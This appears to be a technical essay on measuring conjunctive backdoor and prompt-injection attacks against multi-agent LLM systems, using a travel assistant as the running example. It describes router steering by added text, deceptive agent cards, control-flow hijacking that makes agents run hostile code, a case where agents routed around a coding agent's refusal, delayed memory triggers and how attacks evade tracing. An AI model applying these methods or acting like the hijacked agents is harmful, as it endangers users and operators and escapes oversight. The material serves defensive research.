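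Keyword rules, similarity routers and classifiers usually involve no randomness, so they send the same segment to the same agent every time. For these routers, α and ρ are shares of segments, not probabilities for any one segment. Suppose a classifier sends an account segment to the compromised agent whenever the segment scores at least 0.5. Out of ten account segments, three score above 0.5, four score between 0.4 and 0.5, and three score below 0.4. A key that adds 0.1 to every score moves the middle four across the threshold, so the compromised agent receives seven segments instead of three. This matches an α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.4.

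Whether routing is random or deterministic matters when the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.7 probability of reaching the compromised agent, at least one of three attempts will reach it 97% of the time. If the router is deterministic, a segment that failed will fail again, so the attacker has to change the wording. Once a wording works, it keeps working until the operator changes the router.

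A language model that picks agents may give different answers to the same segment, so its choice is better described as a random draw than as a fixed rule, though the draws need not be independent. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which an orchestrator chose among four coding agents using a running scoreboard of their earlier results. In such a system, an agent that does well early will receive more work later, so each choice changes the odds of the next.

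### How added text moves a router

Some of the clearest measurements of how text affects routing come from routers that choose between language models instead of agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four routers that send easy questions to a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, and hard ones to an expensive model, GPT-4o. The attacker adds text in front of the question. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aims:

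- Cost escalation sends easy questions to the expensive model, which wastes the operator's money.
- Quality hijacking sends hard questions to the weaker model, which makes the answers worse.
- Safety bypass sends harmful requests to the model that is less likely to refuse them.

Besides white-box attackers, who here can read the router's weights, they test gray-box attackers, who see its scores, and box-free attackers, who see neither.

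Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold so that half of the questions went to each model without an attack. The change in that share under attack corresponds to ρ(k), the increase in routing probability that a key k produces. The table gives this change in percentage points for 100 school mathematics problems, averaged over ten added texts. The largest possible change is 50 points.

| Router | To strong model, gray-box | To strong model, box-free | To weak model, gray-box | To weak model, box-free |
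|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on BERT, a small language model | 49.3 | 44.8 | 36.9 | 17.1 |
| Matrix factorisation, which scores each pairing of model and question | 49.6 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 38.7 |
| Ranking by similarity to past questions | 44.8 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 42.9 | 20.2 | 0.9 | 14.9 |

Added text can have a large effect, but the effect depends on the router and the direction. Attackers generally found it easier to make a question look hard than easy. On two other benchmarks, gray-box text meant to steer the Llama router towards the weak model instead reduced that model's share from 50% to 32.5% on one and 42.9% on the other, so ρ(k) can be negative in practice.

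A small change in score can also redirect many questions. For the similarity router, gray-box text raised the strong model's score by an average of only 1.6 points, yet it redirected 90% of the questions previously sent to the weak model. For the matrix factorisation router, it raised the score by an average of 87 points and redirected 99% of those questions. As with the ten account segments, the number of questions just below the threshold matters more than the size of the increase.

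These figures probably overstate what a harmless-looking key could do in the travel assistant. The gray-box and white-box attacks produce garbled strings that would look suspicious in a traveller's request. The box-free text reads like ordinary language, but Zhang and colleagues built it from questions that the same four routers had scored, so the attacker had more information than "box-free" implies. A threshold in the middle of the scores may also let the attacks reroute more questions than an operator's own threshold would. The figures also come from routers that score questions by difficulty, whereas an agent router mostly has to sort them by topic.

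The safety-bypass experiment shows how a routing distribution can predict harm. On 250 harmful prompts, the weak model gave harmful answers 76% of the time and the strong model 10.4%. Gray-box text raised the share of prompts that the matrix factorisation router sent to the weak model from 50% to 96.2%. Weighting each model's rate by its share of prompts predicts a harmful-answer rate of 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 73.4%. For the Llama router, the same calculation is off by up to 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the prompts that a router sends to the weak model are not a random sample.

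The defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that compares each incoming question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. In tests with added texts it had not seen in training, it reduced successful rerouting to zero for all three kinds of attack. It wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of ordinary questions on average and about 4% of genuinely difficult ones. White-box attackers who optimised against both the detector and the router still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, while gray-box attackers who did so never succeeded. Letting the four routers vote made almost no difference, since text that fooled one usually fooled the others.

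Such a detector would reduce the set K of keys that a conjunctive attacker may use. But RerouteGuard was trained to recognise text that makes an easy question look hard, and a key that steers an account question towards one supplier might look different.

### What agents publish about themselves

A router that reads agents' descriptions gives a hostile supplier another way to attract requests. In the A2A protocol, each agent publishes an agent card that lists its name, capabilities and address. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an agent's name and description can influence whether an orchestrator selects it. The taxonomy in *We Have All the Cards* (2026) includes cards that bias selection, misrepresent what an agent can do, or contain altered addresses that send requests to an unintended destination. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) points out that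 systems that use such information generally accept it without checking.

The routing formula treats α as fixed, but an attacker who can alter the account agent's prompt may well be able to edit its card too. A more attractive card would raise α for every account segment, with or without a key. A false address would bypass the formula, because the request would go to the attacker's machine even if the router had chosen a benign agent.

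In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's description can influence a router's choice. They placed one malicious agent among four benign ones in AutoGen, an open-source multi-agent framework in which a language model picks the agent. The malicious agent could not do any of the work, but its description contained instructions aimed at the router. AutoGen picked it for 75.3% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for 67.3% of a set of reasoning problems. Random selection would have picked it 20% of the time.

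Their alternative, ANTAP, never reads descriptions. The platform first gives every agent the same 1,000 benchmark questions. It records +1 when an agent answers correctly without making an unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise. A linear regression on the embeddings of these questions then produces a vector of weights wᵢ for each agent i. When a new question with embedding z arrives, the router calculates

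sᵢ = wᵢ · z

for each agent and picks the one with the highest score. ANTAP picked the malicious agent for 0.2% of the MMLU questions and 0.4% of the reasoning problems.

The test's design partly explains this success. Alsheich and colleagues scored the malicious agent −1 on every benchmark question, which gave ANTAP a strong incentive to avoid it. In a harder test, particular words in a question activated a hidden backdoor in the malicious agent. On questions containing these words, attacks succeeded 0.3% to 2.4% of the time with ANTAP and 73% to 79% of the time with AutoGen. But half of the questions ANTAP learned from also contained the words, so its training had already included examples of the agent misbehaving.

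In a conjunctive attack, the platform would not have the key. The compromised account agent would answer the benchmark questions well and earn a high score, and ANTAP might then send it more account segments. Ignoring agents' descriptions when routing is a good defence against false claims of ability, but it offers little protection against a competent agent with a hidden template.

ANTAP still reads the question, so text in the question can influence it. Alsheich and colleagues tested this with harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the router picked an agent that complied. Adding three tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the success rate from 64% to more than 86% against EmbedLLM, a router that learns an embedding for each model. ANTAP was much less sensitive to added tokens. Its rate started at 55% and stayed between 55% and 63%, even with 16 added tokens. The exact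 levels are uncertain because the paper's text gives ANTAP's starting rate as 65%.

Another experiment varied the number of agents. The attack's success rate against AutoGen was 33.9% with two agents and 34.9% with nineteen. A router that picked at random would have chosen the hostile agent 50% of the time with two agents and about 5% of the time with nineteen. Adding benign agents therefore does not necessarily make an attack less likely to succeed, which is a good reason to measure α instead of assuming it is one divided by the number of agents.

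### Redirecting a task that is under way

Many orchestrators read each agent's report before deciding on the next step, so text that an agent finds halfway through a task can affect everything that follows. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls an attack on these decisions control-flow hijacking. The attacker controls none of the agents and doesn't write the request, but does control a web page or file that the user asks the system to read. The page or file imitates an error report. The agent that reads it passes the false report to the orchestrator, which then calls an agent that can run code.

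Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with older models from OpenAI and Google. They ran each combination of framework, orchestrator, model, input and wording ten times. By their averages, a malicious web page caused the systems to run hostile code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator, but rates for particular models and orchestrators ranged from 2% to 100%. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection almost never worked. The web-page averages for AutoGen may be too low. Its rates for individual models average 67% to 77%, but the paper prints those figures under local files, so it may have swapped the two sets of averages.

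Hostile text can succeed without changing the routing. One of the three AutoGen set-ups calls the agents in a fixed order that no web page can change. The attack still worked there in 77% of attempts, going by the rates for individual models, compared with 67% and 70% under the two orchestrators that choose freely. Much of the text's effect must therefore come from changing what agents do when their turn comes, and these results do not prove that it controls routing. Isolating the effect on routing would require comparing how often the orchestrator calls the code-running agent with and without the hostile page.

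Triedman and colleagues also saw systems work around refusals. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so another agent wrote it and a third ran it. The routing formula allows one draw per segment, but an adaptive orchestrator that gets no useful answer may try again. If each try has an independent 0.3 chance of reaching the compromised agent, the chance of reaching it at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

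### Chains and graphs

The formula covers a star topology, in which the client agent sends every segment directly to a remote agent. Arif and colleagues also test a chain, where segments pass through a sequence of agents, and a DAG, where they pass through a network whose connections never loop back. They describe both in words, without a formula, so anyone repeating these tests would have to look for the rules in their released code. Their explanations of the results also leave the rules unclear. The main text attributes occasional higher success in DAGs to compounded routing paths, while the appendix says that compounding uncertainty makes attacks in chains and DAGs less successful.

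Both effects are possible, because the same picture of a chain fits several rules:

| Rule for a chain | Probability that the key reaches the compromised agent |
|---|---|
| The key has to survive three hand-overs, each with probability 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| The router makes three independent draws at 0.3, and one success is enough | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 |
| Every segment passes unchanged through every agent | 1 |

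In a DAG, the key may have several paths to the compromised agent. If there are two and each delivers the key with an independent probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. In general, a single path with survival probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ delivers the key with probability q₁q₂…qₙ, and independent paths with delivery probabilities r₁, r₂, …, rₘ together deliver it with probability

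1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₘ).

Paths in a real system are rarely independent because they often share an agent. Suppose both paths begin with a planning agent that preserves the key 60% of the time, and each branch then independently delivers it half the time. Each path still has a probability of 0.3, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²), or 0.45. A tester who knows only the probability for each path can conclude that this chance is between 0.3 and 0.6, but can't narrow it further.

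Experiments confirm that intermediate agents can stop an attack. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Tipping the Dominos*) tested two existing attacks that succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts. Neither attack ever got a multi-agent system to carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In one system, a malicious pop-up fooled the agent that browsed the web, but the instruction did not reach the other agents.

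Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole network, which starts with an agent that reads outside content and aims to reach a more privileged agent several steps away. It succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts on three frameworks with five topologies. The attacker did not know the topology in advance but inferred it from the system's answers to ordinary queries, so keeping the topology secret is not a reliable defence. Their proposed defence blocked 94.8% of the spread, although they describe that test as preliminary.

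To plan a path, they use an explicit rule for how contamination spreads. Each agent i has a taint value Tᵢ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). At every step t, the rule averages the previous taint of the agents that feed into agent i, raises the average to a power p greater than 1, and closes that fraction of the gap between the agent's current taint and 1:

Iᵢ(t) = (average of Tⱼ(t − 1) over the agents j that feed into i)^p

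Tᵢ(t) = Tᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − Tᵢ(t − 1)) · Iᵢ(t)

In a one-way chain, every agent has a single source, so a fully contaminated agent fully contaminates the next one, and the taint reaches the end without loss. If an agent instead has one contaminated source and one clean source, and p is 1.4, its taint is 0.38 after one step, 0.61 after two and 0.76 after three.

Liang and colleagues state their taint rule explicitly, so others can dispute it. It differs from the hand-over calculation in ways that matter to a tester. Three hand-overs at 0.8 each leave the attacker with a probability of about one half, while the taint rule gives full contamination. Adding a clean source slows the taint but doesn't affect a key travelling along an independent path. Taint is not a probability, so an operator can't use it in place of P_route without first checking it against measured arrivals.

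Links between agents may also limit how many tokens they carry and how quickly messages arrive. *Agents Under Siege* (Shahroz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) plans attacks on such networks as a maximum-flow minimum-cost problem, a standard calculation for sending as much as possible through a network while keeping a total penalty low. Here the penalty includes the risk of detection. The attack is designed to work whatever order the messages arrive in, and it did up to seven times better than conventional attacks.

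Capacity can produce a sharp cut-off that a survival probability of 0.8 would not capture. For example, two links that carry 30 and 20 tokens can carry 50 in total, but a 40-token key that can't be split fits through neither.

### Estimating the distribution from logs

An operator can use routing logs to determine which formula fits. For each decision, the log should record the segment's text, whether it concerns an account, the agents available at the time, the agent chosen and the router version. The share of ordinary account segments sent to an agent estimates what α would be if an attacker compromised that agent. The same count for flight and hotel segments shows how often stray routing occurs.

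Ordinary travellers don't type the key, so the operator can't estimate ρ(k) from ordinary logs alone. The operator has to replay logged segments through the router with and without the key. Suppose 60 of 200 account segments go to the account agent without the key and 140 do with it. The estimates are then 0.3 for α and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for ρ(k). With two unrelated sets of 200 segments, the 95% confidence interval for ρ(k) would run from about 0.31 to 0.49. Using the same 200 segments both times narrows it to between 0.33 and 0.47, if the key redirects 80 segments to the agent and none away from it.

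If none of 200 flight segments reaches the account agent, the true rate of stray routing could still be as high as 1.5%. The formula's estimate of zero would be a reasonable approximation for such a router, but too optimistic for a company that handles a million flight requests a month.

Replaying segments one at a time gives the wrong answer if the router's choices depend on earlier results. The operator has to replay whole sessions and treat each session as one observation, because 200 decisions from 20 sessions contain much less information than 200 separate requests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* offers a useful design for this case. The experimenters replaced one coding agent with a clean version of the same model to see how the agent's behaviour affected its share of the work. They kept its label, listed size and listed cost the same, and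 did not change the other three agents. In a further control, they removed all size and cost information so that the orchestrator could choose between agents only on their past work.

For a chain, the log must also include the text that each agent passes on. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an agent dropped the key or the router sent the segment elsewhere. If 200 segments enter a chain with the key, and 160, 128 and 102 still have it after successive hand-overs, each hand-over preserves the key about 80% of the time. If the counts were 200, 198, 196 and 102, the overall survival rate would be the same, but nearly all of the loss would occur at the last hand-over. Replacing the agent that caused that loss could then almost double the attacker's chance of success.

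## When an attack counts as activated

A key can reach the compromised agent and still have no effect, because the model behind the account agent might ignore the injected template, misread it, or just answer the question about the rewards balance. In addition to the threat model's activation condition, a tester therefore needs an activation predicate for the experiment. The predicate is a concrete test, run on logs or outputs, that determines whether an episode counts as activated, and its result may not agree with the condition.

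### The conjunctive condition

Arif and colleagues write the condition for a request that the client agent splits into numbered segments. If k is the key, sⱼ is segment number j, aⱼ is the agent that receives it and a* is the compromised agent, then activation occurs if and only if

there is some j for which k ∈ sⱼ and aⱼ = a*.

The attack activates whenever some segment contains the key and the router sends that segment to the compromised agent, and it never activates otherwise.

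Their definition of the attack success rate contradicts the claim that arrival is enough. An attack succeeds only when a segment containing the key goes to the compromised agent and the template activates there for that segment. The rate averages this outcome, scored 1 or 0, over user queries and the router's draws. If arrival were enough, P_template, the probability of activation once the key has arrived, would always be 1.

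The success rates for GPT-5-mini (22%, 51% and 73% at a ρ of 0, 0.4 and 0.8) suggest that P_template is well below 1. If the routing formula describes these runs and each request has one account segment, which carries the key, then the key arrives with probability α + ρ, capped at 1. Only one pair of values then fits the lowest and highest rates, an account affinity α of 0.30 and a P_template of 0.73. These values predict a rate of 0.70 × 0.73, or 51%, for the middle setting, which matches the measurement. The same calculation for Llama-4-Scout gives an α of about 0.28 and a P_template of 0.69, and predicts 47% for the middle setting, which also matches the measurement.

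If arrival alone had activated the attack, the rates for GPT-5-mini would have been about 30%, 70% and 100%. On this reading, the template failed in 27% of the episodes in which the key reached it. Arrival is therefore necessary but not sufficient for activation.

The written condition also leaves out the template. As a control, Arif and colleagues run some episodes in which the agent labelled as compromised has no template. The key can still reach that agent, which satisfies the condition even though there is nothing to activate. A safer version would require a segment with the key, an agent with the template and a router that sends the segment to that agent, and would treat the model's response as random.

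### A reserved string as evidence

Arif and colleagues detect activation with a reserved marker, a unique string that never appears in the output of clean agents. Their code searches the compromised agent's raw output for this string and accepts only an exact match.

The main advantage of this check is that nobody has to judge the output. Two teams that run it on the same outputs will always get the same result, whereas a human or language model acting as judge can make mistakes or give different verdicts on the same output. The check also takes almost no compute, and an agent is very unlikely to produce a long arbitrary string by accident.

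Arif and colleagues also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. An open model should then give nearly the same output for the same prompt each time, so another team may be able to reproduce the outputs as well as the scoring. If the developer of a closed model such as GPT-5-mini changes it, only the scoring of the saved outputs would be exactly repeatable.

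The 73% for GPT-5-mini is the share of episodes in which an agent printed the marker string, which is not a measure of harm. In an example that Arif and colleagues give, the compromised agent retrieves the account summary, prints the marker and adds a note that it has triggered simulated privileged behaviour, but no data leaks. They acknowledge that their criterion does not cover all forms of downstream harm.

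A model may print a meaningless string more readily than it would open another customer's account, because its safety training gives it no reason to refuse the harmless request. The marker rate could therefore overstate how often a harmful version of the same attack would work. Restricting agents to approved tools lowered the success rate, but this result is hard to interpret because an agent doesn't need a tool to print a string.

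Exact matching can also misclassify individual episodes. It counts an activation when the agent refuses but quotes the marker while explaining why, and it misses one when the agent makes an unauthorised database call but omits the marker.

### Two versions of the predicate

Arif and colleagues describe their activation predicate differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, an episode counts as activated if the compromised agent's output contains the marker. In the appendix, the key must also appear in exactly one segment, and the router must send that segment to the compromised agent.

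These versions can give different results for the same logs. In a hypothetical set of 100 episodes with both the key and the template present, the counts might be as follows:

| | Marker printed | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Key reached the compromised agent | 66 | 24 |
| Key went to another agent | 3 | 7 |

Judging success by the marker alone gives a rate of 69%, and the stricter predicate gives 66%. The three extra episodes could have occurred if a request had two account segments and the compromised agent received the one without the key but printed the marker anyway. The same table gives an arrival rate of 90% and a P_template of 66/90, or 73%. If a tester publishes all four counts, readers can calculate any of these quantities.

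Requiring the key to appear in exactly one segment could also exclude real attacks. If a client agent repeated part of the request in two segments, the key might appear in both, and the attack would count as a failure under the stricter predicate even if the compromised agent received the key and printed the marker.

The difference matters most for episodes without a key, where the stricter predicate can never be true and the activation rate would therefore be zero. But Arif and colleagues report activation in 2% to 4% of episodes that had the template but no key, even in the parts of the appendix that state the stricter version. Those rates must come from a looser test, presumably the marker alone.

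### The four regimes

A high success rate with both halves present doesn't prove that the attack needs both. The template might make the account agent misbehave for every customer, or the key might be an ordinary injection that works on any agent. Arif and colleagues therefore run four control conditions, or regimes, which form a two-by-two experiment:

| | Template absent | Template present |
|---|---|---|
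| Key absent | Clean | Template only |
| Key present | Key only | Both |

A conjunctive attack should activate often in the bottom right cell and almost never elsewhere. Statisticians measure such a pattern with an interaction contrast:

contrast = both − key only − template only + clean.

The contrast compares the effect of adding the key when the template is present (both − template only) with its effect when the template is absent (key only − clean). It is zero if the two effects are equal. For instance, a template that causes misbehavior with or without the key might produce rates of 90% in both regimes that contain it and 0% in the other two. The attack would then have a success rate of 90% and a contrast of zero.

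Arif and colleagues report the four rates but not the contrast, which is easy to calculate from their results:

| Model | ρ | Clean | Key only | Template only | Both | Contrast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 51% | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 3% | 73% | 65 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 19% | 14 |
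| Llama-4-Scout | 0.4 | 0% | 3% | 4% | 47% | 40 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.8 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 69% | 62 |

On these two models, the conjunction accounts for most of the measured success. The contrast is somewhat less certain than a single rate because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 50 episodes per regime, the standard error would be about 6 points for the 73% rate and about 7 points for the 65-point contrast.

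A positive contrast still doesn't prove that the template responds to the key. The key is supposed to set off the template, but it also makes the router more likely to pick the compromised agent. For example, a template might ignore the key and print the marker in 90% of the account segments it receives. If α is 0.3 and ρ is 0.4, the template-only rate is 0.3 × 90%, or 27%, and the rate with both is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. The 36-point contrast comes entirely from routing.

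To separate these effects, a tester can divide each rate by the probability that the account segment arrived. For GPT-5-mini at a ρ of 0.8, dividing the template-only rate of 3% by the inferred α of 0.30 gives about 10%. The rate with both halves stays at 73% because the key always arrives. An agent with the template was therefore about seven times as likely to print the marker when the segment contained the key. This is better evidence of conjunctive behaviour than the contrast, although it depends on the inferred α. Logging where each segment went would give the arrival rates directly.

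The contrast can also understate an interaction when the rates are high. If the template alone succeeds 50% of the time and the key alone 10%, the contrast can be at most 40 points, because the rate with both can't exceed 100%. If the two acted independently, they would together succeed 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of the time, giving a contrast of 55 − 60 = −5 points.

### False activation in the main results

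False activation means activation in the key-only or template-only regime. Arif and colleagues describe it as near zero in the caption to their main results table, which covers Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B after optimisation. But the text version of that table lists template-only rates for the fully optimised attack of 40% for Gemma-2B, 50% for Mistral-7B and 20% for LLaMA3-8B, each in one topology. If these figures are right, the contrast is 40 points for each model, while the success rates in the same rows are 80%, 100% and 80%.

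The figures are doubtful because the text version runs the rows for the three topologies together, and some of its success rates don't fit the paper's own summary. For Gemma-2B, the summary gives a minimum of 40%, a mean of 60% and a maximum of 100% over the three topologies. The remaining topology must then also be at 40%, so none of them can be at 80%. For LLaMA3-8B, a minimum of 30%, a mean of 65% and a maximum of 100% imply a middle value of 65%, which also rules out 80%.

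A separate check in the appendix gives average template-only rates of 3% at a ρ of 0 and 4% at 0.8. If that check covered the same three models and three topologies, it could not have included the high rates of 40%, 50% and 20%, because they would bring the average to 12% even with no false activation in the other six combinations. The optimised attack may have produced the gap by placing the template differently, but an error in the text version is at least as likely. Anyone using the high rates should check them against the typeset table and the released code.

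The routing formula provides another check because, in a star with one account segment per request, the template can't act more often than it receives that segment. The template-only rate therefore can't exceed α. If α was about 0.3 for the smaller models too, sustained rates of 40% or 50% would require another route to the compromised agent, such as a chain in which every segment passes through it.

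The key-only rates of 3% to 5% are harder to explain, because an agent without the template has no apparent reason to print the marker. The clean regime has a rate of zero, so the marker doesn't seem to occur in ordinary outputs. Perhaps the code failed to remove the template completely in some episodes. The key might also contain or closely resemble the marker, so that an agent repeating the user's words would print it. In that case, the key would partly serve the template's function. The published rates might also include events other than an exact match. The compromised agent's raw outputs from the key-only runs would probably settle the question.

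The table of results before optimisation presents a similar difficulty, as it gives some key-only rates as 0.0 with a note of 0.2 beside them. According to the caption, these notes mark rare false activations that don't count toward the success rate. If 0.2 is a share of episodes, false activations occurred in one episode in five, which is not rare. But the caption gives no unit, so 0.2 may mean something else.

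### What false activation costs the attacker

Arif and colleagues add the key-only and template-only rates to get a single false activation figure, which is 7% at ρ = 0 and 9% at ρ = 0.8. The two rates come from different experiments, so their sum is not the probability of any event and could in principle exceed 100%.

Reporting the template-only and key-only rates separately is more useful than combining them. Once somebody has planted the template, every ordinary customer is in the template-only regime. The key-only regime requires someone to type the key into a system without the template, which should almost never happen outside a test. The template-only rate therefore matters much more to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

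A template-only rate of 3% is low for an experiment but high for an attack meant to stay secret. If a company ran 100 independent test requests of the same kind, the chance of at least one false activation would be about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Whether anyone noticed would depend on what the agent did. A real attacker would not have the agent print a marker, but an unauthorised database call would still leave a record.

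False activations could also outnumber intended ones. If one request in 10,000 contains the key, the attack works on 73% of these, and the template misfires on 3% of the rest, a million requests would produce 73 intended activations and about 30,000 false ones. At these rates, the template would be more like a fault that affects ordinary customers than a dormant attack.

### Triggers split among more parts

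An attack can require more than two parts to come together. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is about backdoors distributed across a multi-agent system. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until its trigger appears. An attack with m parts activates when all m are in place and the system brings them together, possibly in a particular order.

Splitting an attack into more parts makes it harder to spot but less likely to work. If each of three parts independently has a 0.7 probability of reaching the right agent, all three arrive 34% of the time. Each added part also doubles the number of regimes to test, from four with two parts to eight with three and 32 with five.

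Testers can't safely skip the regimes in between. Imagine an attack that its designers describe as needing parts A, B and C, although any two of them are enough. If a tester runs only the clean system, each part alone and all three together, the attack looks fully conjunctive. The runs with A and B, A and C, or B and C would reveal that it isn't. With three parts, the interaction contrast is

ABC − AB − AC − BC + A + B + C − clean,

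where each term is the activation rate with those parts present.

The hidden half of an attack may also be in the model's weights instead of a prompt. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) concerns backdoors that enter through the AI supply chain, for example when a developer builds an agent on a model that somebody else has altered. The condition then requires the trigger to reach at least one agent that runs on the altered model. If all twenty of the travel assistant's remote agents use that model, routing gives almost no protection.

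Such a backdoor also complicates the control runs, because removing it from the model's weights requires a clean copy of the model, while an injected template can be removed by deleting text. If the tester has only a different model to substitute, the clean and key-only regimes will differ from the others in more than the backdoor, and comparing them won't isolate the backdoor's effect.

### Triggers that act later

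An attack may also span more than one session. An agent might read a malicious instruction in one session, save it in memory or a configuration file, and act on it weeks later in response to an innocent request. The activation condition must then specify the order of events: the agent stores the content, the content persists, and the agent retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

The measured rate of such an attack depends on how many sessions the test covers. Suppose that an agent stores the instruction half the time, that each later session has an independent 20% chance of retrieving it, and that the agent always obeys it once retrieved. The attack would then activate in none of the tests that end with the first session, 10% of those that include one later session, and 45% of those that include ten.

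*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing an attack backwards after someone notices a suspicious tool call, such as a file deletion. The method checks whether the user's request authorised each call's action, target and constraints. It then follows the unauthorised calls back through the log and attributes the incident to indirect prompt injection only if they trace back to outside content, such as a web page.

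For delayed attacks, the search would continue in the earlier session that created or changed the stored content. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 reproduced cases and found the point of injection in more than 85% of them. They consider the sample too small for a general conclusion and leave it out of their formal evaluation. That evaluation used 300 logs of successful attacks from each of two benchmarks, mixed with 1,800 normal requests. The method found the exact log line where the attack entered in 93% of cases on one benchmark and 95% on the other. Because the experimenters kept only attacks that had worked, these rates measure how often the tracing was correct, not how often attacks succeed.

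The tracing rule would probably misclassify a conjunctive attack. It assumes the attacker can't change the user's request, but a conjunctive attacker puts the key there. The injected template is part of the compromised agent's own prompt, so the unauthorised calls wouldn't trace back to outside content. Yao and colleagues treat calls like these as possible misunderstandings or execution errors by the agent. Their method also covers only attacks that lead to tool calls, so it would exclude an attack that only made the agent print a marker.

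When an attack has several steps, a tester should specify which step counts as activation, or report how far each attack progressed. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download software and upload it to a code repository. A malicious instruction on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read some emails, check the account and erase its own working memory, in between steps of the legitimate task. If the agent registers the key but doesn't erase its memory, the attacker gains access but leaves more evidence. That attack might be a success under one predicate and a failure under another.

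### Counting actions instead of words

A benchmark can also define success by what the agent does. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tests indirect prompt injection on agents that carry out long tasks by typing commands into an isolated computer. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios, such as copying login credentials or creating an administrator account. An agent counts as compromised only if the injected text influences its actions or decisions. Noticing, quoting or reasoning about the text alone isn't enough.

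Nguyen and colleagues apply this standard in two ways. Fixed checks inspect the computer at the end of the run for traces such as a changed protected file or a request to the attacker's server. A language model reads the record of the run and labels the run as compromised, not compromised or a refusal. Across 19 models, the mean success rate was 15.4% by the fixed checks and 19.6% by the language model. Part of the gap may come from failed attempts, such as an agent trying to send out a file when the isolated computer blocks the connection, and part may come from the language model's errors.

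They run each task with and without the attack, which corresponds to two of the four regimes. Two are enough here because the attacker adds only the injected text.

The choice of predicate affects how a tester would count the following hypothetical episodes from the travel assistant, in each of which an account segment reaches the compromised agent:

| What the account agent does | Marker only | Marker, key and routing | Influence on actions or decisions |
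|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the key, refuses, and quotes the marker in its explanation | Activated | Activated | Not activated |
| Receives the key and opens another customer's record without printing the marker | Not activated | Not activated | Activated |
| Receives no key, but prints the marker and opens another customer's record | Activated | Not activated | Activated |
| Receives the key, prints the marker and otherwise answers normally | Activated | Activated | Debatable |

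The last row resembles Arif and colleagues' example, so even their typical success might not count under a rule based on actions. The marker is still a reasonable way to test whether two harmless-looking halves can work together, but using it means that their 73% and Nguyen and colleagues' 19.6% measure different events.

A tester could measure something closer to real harm and still detect it as exactly as the marker. For example, the tester could add a fictitious customer to the database and count every call the account agent makes to open that customer's record. Software can detect these calls without a judge, nobody's data is at risk, and the attack counts only if the agent misuses a tool.

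## From the model to a measured success rate

Once testers have an activation predicate, they can score every episode 1 or 0 and report the average as the attack success rate. To interpret this average, readers need to know how many episodes the testers ran, how many attempts the attacker had and how often the scoring was wrong. Arif and colleagues publish enough figures to check much of this for the conjunctive attack.

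### Why the success rate is a product

An episode counts as a success if the key-bearing segment reaches the compromised agent (event A) and the template activates there (event B). The attack success probability π is the probability of both. By the definition of conditional probability,

π = Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) = P_route × P_template,

where Pr(B | A) is the probability of B among the episodes in which A happened. If the key arrives in 140 of 200 episodes and the template activates in 98 of those 140, both factors are 0.7 and the success rate is 98/200, or 49%.

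The equation holds even if routing and activation are dependent, provided P_template is measured only over episodes in which the key arrived. Suppose half of all requests contain a short account segment, which reaches the compromised agent 90% of the time and would activate the template 90% of the time. The other half contain a long one, for which both figures are 10%. The true success rate is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%. A tester who measured each factor over all requests would get 50% for both and predict 25%.

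Separating the factors also shows an operator how much the success rate could rise if routing changed. A success rate of 21% could come from a P_route of 0.3 and a P_template of 0.7, or the reverse. If a new router raised P_route to 1, the rate would rise to 70% in the first case but only to 30% in the second.

### Results on three small models

Arif and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each configuration on three open models. They then summarised the success rates with both key and template present by the lowest, mean and highest values over the star, chain and DAG topologies:

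| Model | Before optimisation (lowest / mean / highest) | After optimisation (lowest / mean / highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 10% / 23% / 40% | 40% / 60% / 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% / 30% / 40% | 40% / 60% / 100% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 20% / 33% / 40% | 30% / 65% / 100% |

The mean gives each topology equal weight, but a travel company runs only one of them and would need the rate for that one. For Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the figures after optimisation imply rates of 40%, 40% and 100% for the three topologies, none of which is near the mean of 60%.

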